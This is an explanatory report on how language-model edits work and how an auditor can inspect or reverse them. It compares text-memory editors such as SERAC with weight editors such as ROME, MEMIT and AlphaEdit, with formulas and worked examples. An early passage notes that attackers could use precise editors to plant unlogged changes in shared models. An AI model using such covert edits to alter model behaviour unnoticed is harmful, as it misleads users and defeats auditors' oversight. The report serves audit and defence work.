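# Auditing edits to language models: edits held in external memory compared with edits written into the weights

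## What is a model edit, and what must an auditor be able to establish about it?

A model edit changes a trained language model's answers about one fact or topic and is meant to leave its other answers unchanged. Language models learn about the world from their training text and store that knowledge in their parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of a model's answers are wrong from the start, and others become outdated as the world changes after training ends.

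Retraining a large model to correct one fact is far too expensive. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) observed in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* that organizations typically deploy large models as static artifacts, whose behaviour they cannot easily change afterwards. Fine-tuning is a cheaper remedy that briefly continues training on examples of the new fact. The model learns the new answer, but tends to give it to other questions too. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, on one invented fact at a time. The model came to prefer the new answer in every case, but it also came to prefer that answer for about nine in ten questions on neighbouring subjects, where the old answer was still correct. Editing methods try to change the intended answer without affecting answers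 about neighbouring subjects.

The same precision is useful to an attacker. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that some editors need a single example, alter a small fraction of the weights and leave the model's speed unchanged, so users have little to notice. Model-sharing platforms let anyone upload a modified copy of a public model, and nobody verifies what the uploader changed. An auditor may therefore have to deal with edits whose makers kept no log or are unwilling to share one.

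### A fact as subject, relation and object

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o): a subject, a relation and an object. The running example here comes from Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. The subject is Germany, the relation is "chancellor of", and a model trained on older text supplies the object Olaf Scholz. Friedrich Merz has held the office since 6 May 2025, according to the News.de profile page *Friedrich Merz*. The edit is then

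(Germany, chancellor of, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz)

and the edit prompt, the wording an engineer gives to the editor, is "The chancellor of Germany is". The base model is the trained model before any edit.

Some edits do not fit into a triple. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents an event, with its participants and attributes, as a list of prompts and answers. Mitchell and colleagues also edit opinions, with instructions such as "Topic: jazz. Sentiment: positive". Most of the experimental evidence, though, concerns triples.

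Where an edit can go depends on how the model computes its answer. Practically all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, which recent editing papers often use, that list has 4,096 entries. The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Layer *l* adds two contributions to the hidden state of token *i*:

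$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt. The term *m* comes from the feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. In the unedited model, the first token of "Olaf Scholz" has the highest probability.

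The feed-forward block consists mainly of two matrices:

$$m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

γ rescales the incoming vector, and the first matrix, W_fc, expands it, typically to four times its length. The function σ suppresses many of the resulting entries, and the second matrix, W_proj, returns the vector to its original size. Geva, Schuster and colleagues interpreted this layer as a memory in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Each unit in the middle responds to some pattern in the input (its key) and adds a fixed vector to the output (its value). Meng and colleagues adopted a looser version, in which the whole middle vector serves as the key and W_proj returns the value. If this interpretation is right, one can change whom the model names as Germany's chancellor by changing what W_proj returns for the "Germany"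 key.

### Scope

An edit that altered the answer to one exact string of words would be useless. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of queries whose correct answer the edit affects. They separate easy cases from hard ones on both sides of the boundary. A hard query inside the scope takes some reasoning to connect with the edit; a hard query outside it looks like an in-scope query and is not one. Their own example was the British prime minister. For the German chancellor the cases look like this:

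| Query | Position | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Germany's chancellor? | inside, easy | Friedrich Merz |
| True or false: Olaf Scholz is the chancellor of Germany. | inside, hard | False |
| Which party does the chancellor of Germany belong to? | inside, hard | CDU (previously SPD) |
| Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023? | outside, hard | Olaf Scholz, as before |
| Who is the chancellor of Austria? | outside, hard | whatever the base model answered |
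| On which continent is Mount Whillans? | outside, easy | whatever the base model answered |

The question about 2023 is difficult because it shares most of its words with the edit prompt, and its correct answer is the name that the edit replaces.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put the requirement as a formula with two cases. Write f⁰ for the base model, f¹ for the model after one edit, y* for the new answer, I for the queries inside the scope and O for those outside. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the two cases are:

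$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f^1(x) = y^{*}, \qquad\quad x \in O \;\Rightarrow\; f^1(x) = f^0(x)$$

Taken literally, the first case is too simple, because the correct answer to the party question is "CDU", not "Friedrich Merz". Each in-scope query needs its own answer, which the metrics below provide.

When a model carries several edits, their joint scope is the union of the individual scopes. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that the correct scope of an edit may be unknown or ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether the chancellor edit covers a request for a short story set in the chancellery. Somebody has to decide which queries are in scope before the auditor looks at the model's answers, or the audit will measure very little.

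### Four metrics

Let f⁰ be the base model and fᵗ the model after *t* edits, and let E_t be the list of those edits, each a prompt *x* with its new answer *y*. Three of the four standard metrics are the same accuracy, computed on different sets of queries. For a set S,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_{y'} f^t(y' \mid x) = y\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the model's most probable answer is the wanted one and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 takes the average. Ren and colleagues give the definitions in this form for a model that has received many edits:

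- Reliability is Acc(E_t), the share of original edit prompts that receive the new answer.
- Generalization is Acc(N(E_t)), where N(E_t) contains rephrasings of those prompts.
- Portability is Acc(D(E_t)), where D(E_t) contains questions about consequences of the edited facts, each with its own correct answer.
- Locality is the share of unrelated queries, O(E_t), whose answers stay as they were:

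$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O(E_t)}\;\mathbb{1}\big[f^t(x) = f^0(x)\big]$$

Locality compares the edited model's answers with the base model's, not with the correct answers, so an error that survives the edit counts as a success. Computing it requires the base model or its answers, so an auditor who receives only the edited model cannot do it. Some papers report drawdown instead, which in question answering is one minus locality.

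Yao and colleagues introduced portability because rephrasings often change only a few words. They test it in three ways. The first replaces the subject with an alias, such as "the Federal Republic" for Germany. The second reverses the relation, as in "Which country has Friedrich Merz as its chancellor?" The third asks for a fact one step removed from the edited one, like the party question above, which is modelled on an example about the American president in the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023). Some editors have trouble with reversal. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, ROME, writes a fact in only one direction, so covering both takes two edits. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), call the related changes an edit should cause ripple effects, and found that prominent editors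 often fail to produce them.

Two test sets, zsRE and CounterFact, appear in nearly every comparison. zsRE is a question-answering set with human-written paraphrases, and in the version that Meng and colleagues use, each record also includes one unrelated fact. CounterFact, which they built, has 21,919 records of false facts to which the base model assigns low probability, together with prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay the same after the edit. The choice of test set particularly affects how locality is measured. CounterFact's neighbours are hard out-of-scope cases, while a random unrelated fact from zsRE is an easy one, which Meng and colleagues found detects damage poorly.

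Scores with the same name do not always come from the same test. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Ren and colleagues let the edited model write out its reply and use a second language model to judge whether the reply has the right meaning, which is much closer to what a user sees.

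The number of edits also matters. In early papers, researchers usually applied one edit, tested the model, and undid the edit before applying the next. But deployed systems accumulate corrections. In the corresponding test, called sequential editing, researchers apply edits one after another to the same model and expect all of them to hold at the end.

### Where the edit is stored

Editors fall into three families according to where they put the edit.

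A weight editor writes the edit into the base model's parameters. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit do this by changing W_proj in one or more layers. The edited model is the same size as before and produces "Merz" where it used to produce "Scholz", but the edit isn't stored as a separate object.

A text-memory editor stores each edit as readable text, such as "Who is the chancellor of Germany? Friedrich Merz", and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a query matches a stored edit, Mitchell and colleagues' SERAC system sends both to a second model, while in-context editing adds the edit to the base model's prompt.

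An adaptor editor also leaves the base weights unchanged, but it stores the edit as numbers attached to a layer. GRACE uses vectors, and WISE uses extra parameters.

Text-memory and adaptor editors are the two kinds of memory-based editor. Both use a router, which decides whether a stored edit applies to a query. Weight editors have no router because every query runs through the altered weights.

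Other papers classify editors differently. Yao and colleagues divide them by whether they change the model's original parameters. Ren and colleagues distinguish four types and group GRACE with SERAC because both keep an external store. For an audit, it makes more sense to group GRACE with WISE, because a person can read SERAC's store but not GRACE's, which is a list of vectors.

### The auditor's four questions

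The auditor may work for the developer, a customer or a regulator. In each case, the auditor must answer four questions to vouch for what an edited model does.

1. Which edits exist? An auditor can open a text memory and read its entries. An edit in the weights offers nothing to open, and without a log the auditor has to infer it from the numbers. Youssef and colleagues, in their work on tracing, pose the problem in just that form: recover the new answer from the edited weights, with neither the original weights nor the edit prompt to hand.

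2. Can the operator remove one edit exactly, while the others keep working? "Exactly" means that the system then behaves as if nobody had ever made that edit. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, take up the case in which the original model and the editing history are both missing. Their stated goal is behaviour close to that of the original model on the removed fact and close to that of the edited model on the remaining ones. That is a weaker standard, and a realistic one for weights of unknown history.

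3. Which queries does the edit change? The intended scope is one set of queries, and the queries whose answers actually moved are another. The auditor looks for rephrasings that the edit missed as well as neighbours that it hit by mistake.

4. Can the old answer return? A memory-based editor leaves "Scholz" intact in the base weights, so an in-scope query that the router fails to catch will still receive it. Such a query is a bypass. Weight editors alter the stored association itself, but altering need not mean erasing, and Youssef and colleagues got original answers back out of edited weights.

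In this report, inspectability means the extent to which an auditor can find out which edits exist and what each one does. Reversibility means the precision with which an operator can remove one edit while the others keep working.

### What somebody intended and what the system does

Much of what an auditor receives will be a record of what people intended to change. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a good record as a chronological, tamper-evident ledger of what changed, when, and who authorized it. The ledger covers changes to weights, prompts and retrieval indexes, each as a versioned asset. The entry for the chancellor edit could therefore look much the same whichever family of editor made it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's assistant has recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and the ledger lets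 the bank's investigators establish which model version and prompt template were live that day and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix.

Auditors cannot establish from the ledger's change entries that the model now answers "Merz". The logged edit may have failed, it may work for the edit prompt but not for a paraphrase, or a later edit may have damaged it. They also cannot rule out an edit that nobody logged. They have to examine the system itself, but querying it does not show why it answers "Merz". The cause may be an edit, recent enough training data, or a prompt that contained his name. Ojewale and colleagues also want the ledger to include evaluation results, with a note of what the evaluators tested and on which data. The ledger would then record observed behaviour, though only for the version tested.

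The record of an edit is most closely tied to the system's behaviour when the edit is stored in a text memory. The line about Merz states what the operator wanted, and the system uses the same line to answer. But the line affects the answer to a query only if the router selects it.

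## How do weight editors write a fact into a model?

A weight editor has to change what W_proj returns for Germany while keeping its output almost the same for the many other facts that the matrix helps the model recall. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for one fact at a time. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are later variations on its formula.

### ROME, step by step

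ROME needs a layer to edit, and Meng and colleagues choose it with an experiment called causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". During a normal run they record every hidden state. They then add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which makes "Seattle" much less probable. Finally they repeat the noisy run but put back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. The resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer *o* is that state's indirect effect:

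$$IE = P(o \mid \text{noisy subject, one state restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noisy subject})$$

They tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks had a much larger effect than attention (up to 6.6 points compared with 1.6). ROME therefore edits a feed-forward block in a middle layer and acts on the last token of the subject. Because the layer comes from averages over many facts, an engineer chooses it once per model and uses it for every edit.

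ROME next reads the subject's key, the vector that enters W_proj when the model processes the word "Germany". That vector varies with the preceding words, so ROME averages it over N short random openings x_j, each followed by the subject *s*:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s), \qquad k(x) = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a + h)\big)$$

Here *a* is the attention output and *h* is the incoming hidden state, both at the subject's last token. The symbols σ, γ and W_fc denote the parts of the feed-forward block described earlier.

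This key represents Germany and hardly reflects the chancellorship. In an ordinary left-to-right model, a token can draw only on the words before it. As Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) describe in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, the model therefore gathers attributes of the subject at the subject's position and later, at the end of the prompt, selects the one the question asks for. A prompt about Germany's capital produces much the same key as one about its chancellor, so an edit under that key affects both. The edit doesn't work in reverse because it stores nothing under a key for Merz.

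The next step is to find a value: an output for the feed-forward block that makes the model answer "Friedrich Merz". An optimizer searches for the vector *z* that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big(o^{*} \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_{m:=z}(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

and the best *z* becomes the value v*. The notation m := z means that *z* takes the place of the block's normal output at the last subject token. The edit prompt is *p*, the new answer is o*, and p' is the prompt "Germany is a". The first term falls as "Friedrich Merz" becomes more probable. The second, D_KL, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and it penalizes vectors that change what the model takes Germany to be. No weights have changed up to this point.

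The last step writes the pair into the matrix. Let W be the current W_proj and Ŵ the edited one, and let K and V hold the existing keys and values as columns. ROME requires an exact result for the new pair and the least possible disturbance to the old ones:

$$\text{minimize } \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This problem has a closed-form solution, meaning that one calculation gives the answer and no training is necessary:

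$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{T}$$

The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the target output and the matrix's current output for the key k*. C is the uncentred covariance matrix of the keys, which records which directions in key space are common in ordinary text. Nobody has a list of the keys from the original training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The superscript T turns a column into a row, so the update is a column times a row, which is a matrix of rank one. With a hidden state of 4,096 entries and a key four times as long, W has about 67 million entries, but two vectors with about 20,000 entries in total determine the whole update.

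The formula also gives the effect on any other key *k*. The output for that key moves by

$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for k* itself. For other keys, it measures their overlap with k*, and C⁻¹ gives less weight to overlap in directions that are common in ordinary text.

The released code did not quite follow this formula. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that the code used the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. When those two keys differ greatly, the update can become enormous, and a single edit may reduce the model to repeating one word. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the failure in GPT-2 XL with an edit placing China in Antarctica. The subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, a case already known to be risky. Perplexity,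 a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. An edit to "The capital of Germany is", where the one-token subject comes later in the sentence, did not cause this damage, and the chancellor prompt has the same structure.

Gupta and colleagues' corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.9% of the edited prompts, compared with 62.4% with the original code. The model still degraded, but more slowly. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that with consistent keys the dangerous edits no longer wreck the model but mostly fail to change its answer, because a user's bare prompt still produces the unusual key. An audit log that lists only "ROME" doesn't show whether the original or the corrected code ran.

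### Why a later edit disturbs an earlier one

A matrix W with two inputs and one output is enough to show the problem. Let W start at [0, 0], and let C be the identity matrix, so no direction is more common than another. The update is then (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Edit 1 has key (1, 0) and target 1. W outputs 0 for this key, so the gap is 1 and W becomes [1, 0]. Edit 2 has key (0.8, 0.6) and target 0. W now outputs 0.8 for this key, so the gap is −0.8. The update is −0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.64, −0.48), and W becomes [0.36, −0.48].

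| | W | Output for key (1, 0) | Output for key (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | 0 | 0 |
| After edit 1 | [1, 0] | 1 | 0.8 |
| After edit 2 | [0.36, −0.48] | 0.36 | 0 |

Edit 2 now meets its target exactly, but the output for edit 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.36. The loss of 0.64 is the size of the gap (0.8) times the overlap between the keys (also 0.8). If the second key had been (0, 1), the output for edit 1 would have stayed at 1. The second calculation has no separate term for edit 1, which is already part of W.

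In a real model, two edits about the same subject are especially hard to keep separate. A correction to the name of Germany's chancellor and another to the name of its president have nearly the same key, and the objective for the later value has no term that protects the earlier answer. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tracked the loss of earlier edits in GPT-J as new ones were added one at a time. The model forgot earlier edits under both ROME and MEMIT, but it forgot only a little over a third as many with MEMIT.

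### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

Some of this damage is avoidable if the operator has all the edits at the start. In the example, the row [1, −1.33] gives 1 for the first key and 0 for the second, but an editor that handles them one at a time has no reason to find it. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built MEMIT to take the whole batch together. For *n* old associations and *u* new ones, each with a key k_i and a wanted output m_i, it minimizes

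$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat{W}k_i - m_i\|^2 + \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\|\hat{W}k_i - m_i\|^2$$

With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and the new outputs as the columns of M₁, the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

R contains the gaps for all the new facts at once. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ gives more weight to the old associations relative to the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, but ROME imposes the new fact as an equation that must hold, while MEMIT only includes the fact's error in the sum it minimizes. A MEMIT edit can therefore miss its target slightly so that it causes less disturbance elsewhere.

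MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, counting from 0. For each fact, an optimizer finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce at the last subject token. MEMIT first changes layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference between layer 8's current state and this target. That change alters the input to the layers above, so MEMIT recomputes the hidden states before assigning a fifth of the remaining difference to layer 4. It repeats this for each layer up to layer 8, which takes the remainder.

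Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edit prompts, compared with 21.0% when they used ROME to write the same facts in sequence.

### AlphaEdit: changes in unused directions

MEMIT balances old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead restrict the directions in which the matrix may change. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and look for directions in key space that those keys hardly use. They find them by breaking K₀K₀ᵀ down into its eigenvectors, each of which has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the keys use that direction. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 become the columns of a matrix Û, and

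$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{T}, \qquad (W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx W K_0$$

Multiplying an update by P, the projection onto the null space of the preserved keys, removes the part that would act on those keys. The null space is the set of directions in which the keys have no component. Fang and colleagues state the result as an equality, which would hold if the corresponding eigenvalues were exactly zero. The result also covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample.

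In the two-edit example, suppose that (1, 0) is a preserved key. P then allows changes only to the second entry of W. That entry has to fall to −1.33 to make the output for (0.8, 0.6) equal 0. The resulting row, [1, −1.33], satisfies both edits, but the change is larger than ROME's (1.33 compared with 0.8). The editor could not change the output for a new key that had no component in the permitted directions.

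Keys from earlier edits are not in the Wikipedia sample, so AlphaEdit protects them differently, by adding a penalty to its objective. With K_p for the earlier keys and I for the identity matrix, its update and the sequential version of MEMIT's are:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^{T}\,(K_pK_p^{T} + K_1K_1^{T} + K_0K_0^{T})^{-1}$$

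A penalty is weaker than a projection. If every direction is open (P = I), the AlphaEdit formula turns the row [1, 0] into roughly [0.81, −0.29]. The output for edit 1 is then 0.81 instead of 0.36, but the output for edit 2 is 0.48 instead of 0. The exact figures depend on the scale of this toy example, but protecting the old edit does weaken the new one. The formula needs only the running total K_pK_pᵀ, so even AlphaEdit's own records don't have to list the edits.

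After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, Fang and colleagues counted 98.9% of the edits as successful with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.6%, so AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends heavily on the model.

### MEND: a learned update

MEND trains a second, small network to propose the weight change. Fine-tuning on an edit starts from a gradient, a matrix that records how the error responds to each weight. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, use the fact that, for each token, this matrix is the product of two vectors, *u* (the input to the layer) and δ (the gradient at its output). The small network turns *u* and δ into new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edited weights are W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. For a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, the network handles 2*d* numbers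 instead of *d*². It is trained on many sample edits, with a loss that rewards the right answer to a rephrased prompt and penalizes any change on an unrelated one. MEND can then make a new edit in one step, but it is trained to edit one particular set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it deteriorates as successive edits move the model away from them. *PropMEND* (2025) extends the method, aiming to carry an inserted fact over to related questions.

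### Is the traced layer the right one to edit?

ROME's design suggests that if causal tracing finds the layer that holds a fact, editing that layer should work best for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at each of nine layers with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. At ROME's default layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most others it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

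Despite those percentages, no single layer was far better than the rest. ROME achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer probably accounts for much of the variance. More importantly, ROME could insert a fact at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Since every layer adds to the same hidden state, a strong enough signal from one can override what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

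Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They still credit tracing with showing that the last subject token is important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

Work from 2026 mostly supports them, including on newer models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer in turn. Using one well-chosen layer per model and dataset did nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact, usually within a few points. Tracing did not always identify that layer. On WikiBio, a set of biographical statements, r-ROME's accuracy on Gemma3 was 0.93 with the best layer for each fact, 0.85 with the best fixed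 layer and 0.68 with the traced layer. Tracing still beat a random choice, and their gradient-based method beat tracing in most comparisons.

Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on the wording of the prompt. They used only a handful of hand-picked prompts, but their result agrees with the larger experiments.

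Results are more mixed for diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing matched the most effective layers almost perfectly in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33).

Weight editors have no settled rule for choosing which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) still picks its block of layers by causal tracing, while *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) picks a layer for each fact by activation strength. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing the last three layers, the traced layers, and layers chosen separately for each input on Gemma3. Their reliability scores differed by at most about 1.3 points.

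An auditor who finds the edited layer learns where an engineer chose to write the edit, but that layer is poor evidence of where the base model stored "Olaf Scholz". Tracing the chancellor fact is also an unreliable way to guess which layer somebody edited.

### What the edit leaves behind

After the edit, the prompt, the key and the value are lost unless someone saved them. The changed matrix, Ŵ, remains, but it contains no list of facts.

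An operator who kept the original matrix can subtract it from the edited one to recover the update. After a single ROME edit, the update is partly readable because each of its rows is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, so multiplying by C gives the key up to scale. The auditor can then compare that key with the keys of candidate subjects to see whether Germany matches.

After several edits, subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives only the sum of the updates. In the worked example, the result is [0.36, −0.48], which is the sum of [1, 0] and [−0.64, −0.48] but also of many other pairs. Separating the edits requires a saved copy of each update. Even with those copies, it is difficult to remove one edit cleanly because the edits overlap. A MEMIT batch combines its facts from the start, making one update per layer for perhaps thousands of facts.

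Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, conclude that ROME and MEMIT also suppress the original fact instead of overwriting it. Benz and colleagues saw a related oddity when they used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24 of 48, whereas "South" had taken the lead only at layer 42 before the edit.

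## How do editors that store corrections as text work?

A text-memory editor keeps the edit prompt and the new answer, which a weight editor discards. For every query, the system must check whether a stored edit applies and, if so, produce an answer consistent with it. SERAC uses a separately trained network for each step. In-context editing uses the base model to answer and, in some versions, to check relevance too.

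### How SERAC handles a query

Mitchell and colleagues designed SERAC as a wrapper around a base model whose weights it never reads or changes. It has three parts:

- The edit cache is a list of edits in plain text.
- The scope classifier, *g*, takes one stored edit *z* and a query *x* and returns the probability that *x* lies within the scope of *z*.
- The counterfactual model, *h*, is a small language model that reads the edit and the query together and answers as if the edit were true.

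When a query arrives, the classifier scores it against every edit in the cache. Let i* be the edit with the highest score and β that score. With f⁰ for the base model, the system's answer is

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f^0(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5 \end{cases} \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, g(z_i, x), \quad \beta = g(z_{i^*}, x)$$

If the cache is empty, the base model answers every query. Now suppose the cache holds the line "Who is the chancellor of Germany? Friedrich Merz" and this line gets the highest score for each query below. The scores are invented for illustration.

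| Query | Score | Which model answers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Germany's chancellor? | 0.97 | counterfactual model | Friedrich Merz |
| True or false: Olaf Scholz is the chancellor of Germany. | 0.81 | counterfactual model | False |
| Who is the chancellor of Austria? | 0.30 | base model | same as before the edit |
| Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023? | 0.60 | counterfactual model | probably Friedrich Merz, which is wrong |

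SERAC does not send the question about Germany's chancellor to the base model, so the "Scholz" in that model's weights cannot affect the answer. It sends the Austrian question to the base model unchanged, so the answer is exactly what it would have been without SERAC. The weak point is a question like the one about 2023. If the classifier wrongly selects the edit, no later step corrects the mistake, and the counterfactual model is unlikely to answer correctly. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' tests, it answered only 4% of hard out-of-scope questions correctly.

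The party question poses a different problem because the stored line doesn't mention the CDU, so Merz's party has to be in the counterfactual model's own weights already. That model is often much smaller than the base model. In the question-answering tests, Mitchell and colleagues paired T5-small with a T5-large base model. If the base model contains more information about German politics, that information goes unused because the base model never receives the query.

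### Training the two networks

Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier and the counterfactual model separately, on a collection of sample edits. Each edit comes with some queries inside its scope, x_in, with their correct answers y_in, and some outside it, x_out. The two losses are

$$\ell(g) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log g(z, x_{in}) + \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{out})\big)\big]$$

$$\ell(h) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_h(y_{in} \mid z, x_{in})\big]$$

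Training teaches the classifier to score in-scope queries, those to which an edit applies, near 1 and out-of-scope queries near 0. It teaches the counterfactual model to give the correct answer a higher probability. The counterfactual model trains only on in-scope queries, so it learns to use the edit every time. This makes it dependable on correctly routed queries but very poor on misrouted ones.

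Neither loss involves the base model, so one trained editor can serve several base models. Mitchell and colleagues got nearly identical results when they attached theirs to T5 models of different sizes. The drawback is that somebody has to assemble the sample edits from which the classifier learns what counts as in scope. If those edits include no questions about the past, for example, the classifier is unlikely to learn to distinguish the chancellor in 2023 from the chancellor today.

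Mitchell and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. The embedding classifier converts the edit and the query into vectors separately and computes the probability that the query is in the edit's scope as g = exp(−d²), where *d* is the distance between the vectors. A cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 0.83, so the scope of an edit is in effect a ball of that radius around its vector. This classifier is fast because the system can compute the vector of each stored edit once and reuse it.

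The cross-attention classifier reads the edit and the query together, so each word of one can affect how the network interprets each word of the other. It is slower, because it has to process every pair of edit and query, but better at telling apart nearly identical sentences. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two claims about coronavirus deaths in the United States, one giving 105,000 and the other 111,000. A single vector for each sentence may not preserve that difference. On their fact-checking task, cross-attention reduced the share of changed out-of-scope answers from about 25% to 7%, while a larger classifier of the same kind brought little improvement.

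### Order, conflict and competition

SERAC scores each stored edit separately against the query, then takes the one with the highest score. Two caches with the same contents therefore produce the same answers, regardless of the order in which the operator added the edits or whether they were added all together. The only exception is an exact tie for the highest score. Mitchell and colleagues note that the other editors they tested do not guarantee this consistency.

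The rule also limits the damage a new edit can do, because the new edit changes the answer to a query only if it scores at least 0.5 and higher than every edit already in the cache. In SERAC, the chancellor edit therefore keeps working unless another edit scores higher on the same queries. In the worked example for weight editors, by contrast, a second edit reduced the output for the first from 1 to 0.36.

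However, one line can interfere with another if the two contradict each other. Suppose an operator stored "Who is the chancellor of Germany? Olaf Scholz" in 2023, to correct a model that still answered "Angela Merkel", and added the Merz line in 2025 without deleting the old one. Both lines match the question "Who is Germany's chancellor?", and SERAC uses the one with the higher score, regardless of which was added first. Since the lines differ only in the name, their scores will probably be close, and a slight rewording of the question could change which one wins. A query that mentions Scholz may even favour the outdated line. Because the newest edit has no priority, the operator has to replace old lines instead of just adding new ones. An auditor can at least find such a conflict by reading the cache.

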